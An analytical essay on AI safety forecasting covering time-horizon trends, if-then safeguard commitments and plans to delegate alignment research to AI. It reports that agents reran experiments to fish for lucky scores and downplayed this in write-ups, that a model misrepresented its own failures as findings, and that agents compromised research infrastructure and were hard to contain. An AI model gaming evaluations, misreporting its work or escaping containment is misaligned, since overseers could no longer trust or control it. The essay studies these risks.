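Tests of whether models can automate AI research stopped being informative before the models clearly had that ability. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's tests in early 2026 that they could no longer show a limit, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model couldn't automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options for the survey. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company kept its rating for this risk at "low" in August, but with less conviction, because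 its best task-based tests had also stopped being informative. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has given its newest models its highest rating, which leaves little room to argue that they are safe because of what they cannot do.

Once a model is able to help cause harm, mistakes in its safeguards matter much more. The same post reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The gap would have been harmless if the model had been unable to help with such weapons.

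### Calculating an expiry date

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, offers a way to estimate how long an inability argument will last. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

**wait = doubling time × log₂(task length ÷ current horizon)**

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. For example, a horizon of 10 hours must double three times to reach 80.

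Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of 16 hours or more at 50% reliability and 3 to 4 hours at 80% for leading models tested in early 2026. It puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, starting from 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours after about six doublings, or 770 days, in June 2028.

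But by then the model would complete the project half the time, so the inability argument would have failed long before. METR's method assumes that success becomes steadily less likely as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so making a task five times longer cuts the odds of success from 4 to 1 down to even. If the pattern continues, each further fivefold increase also divides the odds by four, lowering the chance of success to 20% and then to about 6%.

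| Chance of success at which the argument fails | 50% horizon at that point | Time left from 5 December 2026 | Range from the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 hours | 18 months | 13 to 24 months |
| 20% | 200 hours | 9 months | 6 to 12 months |
| 6% | 40 hours | None | None |

How long a safety argument can rely on an AI's inability depends more on what chance of success is acceptable than on the uncertainty in the doubling time. An argument that requires the AI's chance of success to stay below 6% already fails, while one that allows any chance below 50% holds for about another year and a half.

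The true range is wider than the table shows. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move every date by about five months. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. Reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had not completed them legitimately, so the raw scores made models look better than they were.

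The shape of the trend is uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a doubling time that includes that easier range may be too short for longer tasks. But progress may also have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the horizon had been doubling twice as fast since May, the 18 months in the first row would shrink to six.

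The strongest disagreement is over whether these tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He converts scores on a general index of AI ability into task lengths and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. His central estimate for real work at OpenAI is 1/133 of that, or about 12 minutes. If the 50% horizon is again five times longer, it is one hour and would take about three and a half years to reach 1,000 hours at METR's doubling time. Naam thinks real-world progress is slower than that, though his critics have questioned whether some of the internal tasks were possible.

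Which estimate to use depends on the harm. Breaking into a computer system is fairly similar to METR's tasks, because the attacker can tell whether an attempt worked and try again. Running a secret project inside a company for months involves much more judgement and many unclear goals, so Naam's figures are more relevant. A developer who isn't sure should use the earlier date to decide when to test again.

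### If-then commitments

Developers can also tie safeguards to abilities they observe. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help.

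People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still agree to promise protections if it does. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away expects to give up almost nothing by agreeing, and someone who expects it next year gets the protections they want. The promise also avoids Nordmann's complaint about foreshortened conditionals, since nobody has to treat the "if" as true before it happens.

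Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that follow this pattern. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Both laws let companies choose their own thresholds.

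However, an if-then commitment depends on a forecast, because the company must start building the protections before it sees the capability that triggers their use. If the protections take 12 months to build and the company tests its models every three months, it needs 15 months' warning. At a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon grows about twelvefold in that time, so a company worried about 1,000-hour projects should start work when the horizon reaches about 86 hours. If the doubling time were 65 days, it would have to start at about 8 hours, which models had already passed by the spring of 2026.

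### Do the triggers work?

Testing is often too slow or incomplete to trigger a commitment on time. METR says that measuring a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious successes. It doesn't promise to measure every model. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but it warns in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

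Public tests can also miss the most capable models. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report covered Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. If a company did so, a commitment that applies only on release would never take effect for those models, even though the company's staff and systems would be exposed to them. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

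Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the outside tester METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the public can't always check the results of such testing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

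Companies can also change their commitments as the thresholds get closer. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The policy campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering dangerous biology requests.

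Some revisions are reasonable. A threshold written in 2023 may describe an ability that turned out to be harmless, or rely on a test that no longer works. But if a company can weaken a promise whenever it becomes expensive to keep, outsiders should give the promise little weight when they estimate risk. They can trust a revision more if the company publishes it, with reasons, before it knows how its next model will score. California's law requires a company to publish and justify a major change only within 30 days of making it.

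Tests must also be able to show whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is progress at twice the rate before AI assistance. METR estimated that progress in October was twice as fast as in a somewhat later baseline period, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI. This range is too wide to show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

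## Can a safety plan count on future AI to do the safety work?

Anthropic treats AI that doubles the speed of AI research as a warning threshold. Arguments for delegating safety work to AI rely on the same ability, because AI that can do AI research might also work out how to make later AI safe. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build AI that can do this, and experiments from 2026 show how much of the work AI can already do.

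### Four premises

A delegation argument needs four premises:

1. Ability: AI becomes able to do alignment research.
2. Order: this happens before AI becomes too dangerous to use for the purpose.
3. Trust: people can either trust the AI's work or check it.
4. Time: developers can apply the results before someone builds the AI that needs them.

People often defend the plan by pointing out how fast AI is improving. That supports the ability premise, but not the order premise. Suppose AI will be able to do alignment research in four years and will be too dangerous to use in six. If all progress becomes twice as fast, those times shrink to two years and three. The order is the same, but developers have one year to use the results instead of two. If AI was going to become too dangerous before it could do the research, faster progress would only make that happen sooner.

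Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but can't yet overpower people. How long this period lasts depends partly on people's defences, since better containment lets developers safely use more capable systems. Carlsmith considered automated alignment research the most important way to use AI for safety.

One reader of his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, suspected that the order is naturally unfavourable, because companies can measure capability objectively, for example by revenue, and try again after a failure, while alignment depends on people's judgment and a bad enough mistake would leave no second chance. Anthropic warns in its August report on automated alignment research that some faults may appear only after an AI has been working for days, so alignment experiments may become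 slower while capability researchers still get quick feedback.

### Plans and deadlines

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it at scale with vast computing power. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. As with the American fusion plan of 1976, a realistic forecast should have included the chance that the promised resources would not arrive.

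Google DeepMind listed its assumptions when it published its approach to AGI safety in April 2025. It assumed that developers would keep using today's basic methods, that AI would not stop at human ability, that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and that AI might speed up its own development. It also assumed that capabilities would not jump suddenly for a given amount of computing power and research effort. A plan to delegate safety work to AI depends heavily on this last assumption, since a large jump could skip the period in which AI is useful for that work but not too dangerous. Even without such a jump, progress can be very fast in calendar time if AI does a year's worth of research in a month.

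According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman announced two targets in October 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted an AI that could help with research about as well as an intern, and by March 2028 it wanted a stronger system that could work as a researcher. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached the first target by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

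By that definition, the slip factor was about 1, much better than for most builders' promises. But the definition is easy to satisfy because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' recent successes needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, but eWeek points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

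The target of March 2028 was 29 months away when Altman announced it. If the wait stretches by the factor of 2 typical of builders' promises, it will last 58 months, until August 2030. Even if the system arrives on time, it will be able to do capability research as well as alignment research, so meeting the target won't establish the order premise. OpenAI doesn't claim that it will, and says it doesn't yet know how to reach fully automated AI research safely and that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

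### Two experiments on alignment

The strongest evidence for delegation comes from problems with a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who will have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher gets 60% on a test and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 15/20, or 0.75.

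Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and scored 0.97, costing about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on. Their second-best method made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, co-wrote it.

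In the August experiment, Anthropic gave a team of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce each of ten faults in small models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on those after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so a developer can afford many more attempts by agents.

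Their methods may also have made the models less capable. Anthropic rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its tests used so few questions that a drop of ten percentage points could pass. All ten winning models scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

In the test most relevant to delegation, which was smaller, a weaker AI helped align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is impressive, but an audit of known faults can't show whether the model has one that nobody thought to test for.

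### Research without a ready-made score

AI does less well when it has to manage a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after adjusting for the extra time it took, and Fable's achieved none. Later models that had probably seen the paper in training also failed to match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty.

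This comparison was harder than Anthropic's because human researchers had already developed and tested the paper's technique. It is also only one paper. Still, Sol and Fable were among the best models of the summer, and research on how to train AI is similar to much of alignment research.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing charts. People grade the output against the standard Epoch expects of an employee, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in October. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch had removed one task, making basic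 charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

The next round, in November, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

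The part of the job that AI misses may be the hardest, so an average of 82% doesn't mean it can do 82% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that people would have rejected or revised every one of the October outputs if a colleague had submitted it. But Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points between the two rounds. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can't yet run safety research alone, but weak evidence about what it will be able to do in 2028.

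### Can people check the work?

Alignment research is harder to check than mathematics or code. A computer can check every line of a proof, and a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but nobody can safely test an alignment method on a superintelligent AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), develops this objection.

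In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which AI agents help produce safety cases for each new generation of agents and gradually take over more of the research as they improve. In the last step, people hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, such as deciding whether we can learn anything about a much larger model from an experiment on a small one. If people judge such work badly, they will miss the agents' mistakes too.

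A small error rate can matter a lot because a safety assessment combines many results. Suppose it depends on ten findings, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It rises to about 78% if reviewers catch and correct half the flaws, and to about 95% if they correct nine out of ten. The assessment may look equally convincing in all three cases. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that the handover might seem fine at first, which could make people complacent.

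Checking is even harder when agents cheat. In the August experiment, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. Both models in Owen and Bye's test also reran methods for this reason. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its write-up. Agents have also misbehaved more seriously outside tests. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that the company had not disclosed it.

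The usual reply is that checking research is easier than producing it. Leike made this argument in 2022, when he was leading alignment work at OpenAI. A reviewer can find a flaw in an experiment without being able to invent a better one, and Anthropic and Epoch did catch the cheating just described. But Owen and Bye note that having to check every result makes AI less useful for research. Developers can save time by using AI reviewers, but those may miss the same flaws the researchers miss. In Epoch's November study, models preferred their own output to better human work.

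Other defenders point out that much safety work is ordinary engineering. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* observes that many alignment tasks involve writing and debugging code, using computing power and finding good training data. AI is already good at writing and debugging code. Developers can give this engineering work to an AI without trusting its opinion on whether a system is safe, as long as they test what it builds.

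The work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up safety work. Suppose AI can do 60% of safety work instantly, and people need as long as before for the other 40%. The whole job then takes 40% as long, so it goes 2.5 times faster. If AI can do 80% of capability research on the same assumptions, that research goes five times faster, and safety work falls behind even though it has sped up.

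In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests starting with alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal methods such as mathematical proof. AI could then do a huge amount of this work, some of which would help people safely automate the rest. Anthropic's April experiment was a small attempt at this, since better ways for weak supervisors to train strong models could help people train AI for tasks they can't easily grade. Starting this way is the most plausible form of the delegation argument because it doesn't require people to trust AI with the hardest questions at first. But the extra step requires more time between useful AI and dangerous AI.

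### How much depends on the order

Suppose the ability premise has an 80% chance of being true, the order premise 50%, the trust premise 60% and the time premise 70%. As in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so we can multiply them:

**0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.168, or about 17%**

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why enthusiasm about AI progress isn't enough. Becoming certain that AI will be able to do alignment research raises the result only from 17% to 21%, while becoming certain of the order doubles it to 34%.

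The order premise also affects the time premise. If the right order is unlikely, then even when alignment research does come first, it will probably be by a small margin, which leaves little time to apply the results. The last two columns of the table make a rough allowance for this:

| Chance of the right order | Plan works, with time at 70% | Adjusted time premise | Plan works, with time adjusted |
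|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 30% | 1% |
| 30% | 10% | 50% | 7% |
| 50% | 17% | 70% | 17% |
| 70% | 24% | 80% | 27% |
| 90% | 30% | 90% | 39% |

With the adjustment, raising the probability of that order from 10% to 90% makes the plan 27 times more likely to work. An optimist and a pessimist who agree about everything else could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Catastrophe could be avoided even if the plan fails, since AI may turn out to be easy to align, people may solve the problem themselves, or governments may stop dangerous development, so a 17% chance that the plan works doesn't imply an 83% chance of catastrophe. Even the lower figures can justify paying for automated alignment research, which is cheap, but not building more dangerous AI in the expectation that the research will succeed.

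Some evidence suggests that the time available for safety work is shrinking. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and according to Mowshowitz, there was no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, warns that such acceleration could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards.

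Developers can improve the order by putting more of their computing power into safety research, or by delaying their most dangerous systems. A delay helps less if the computing power it frees goes into other AI development. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence of critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.
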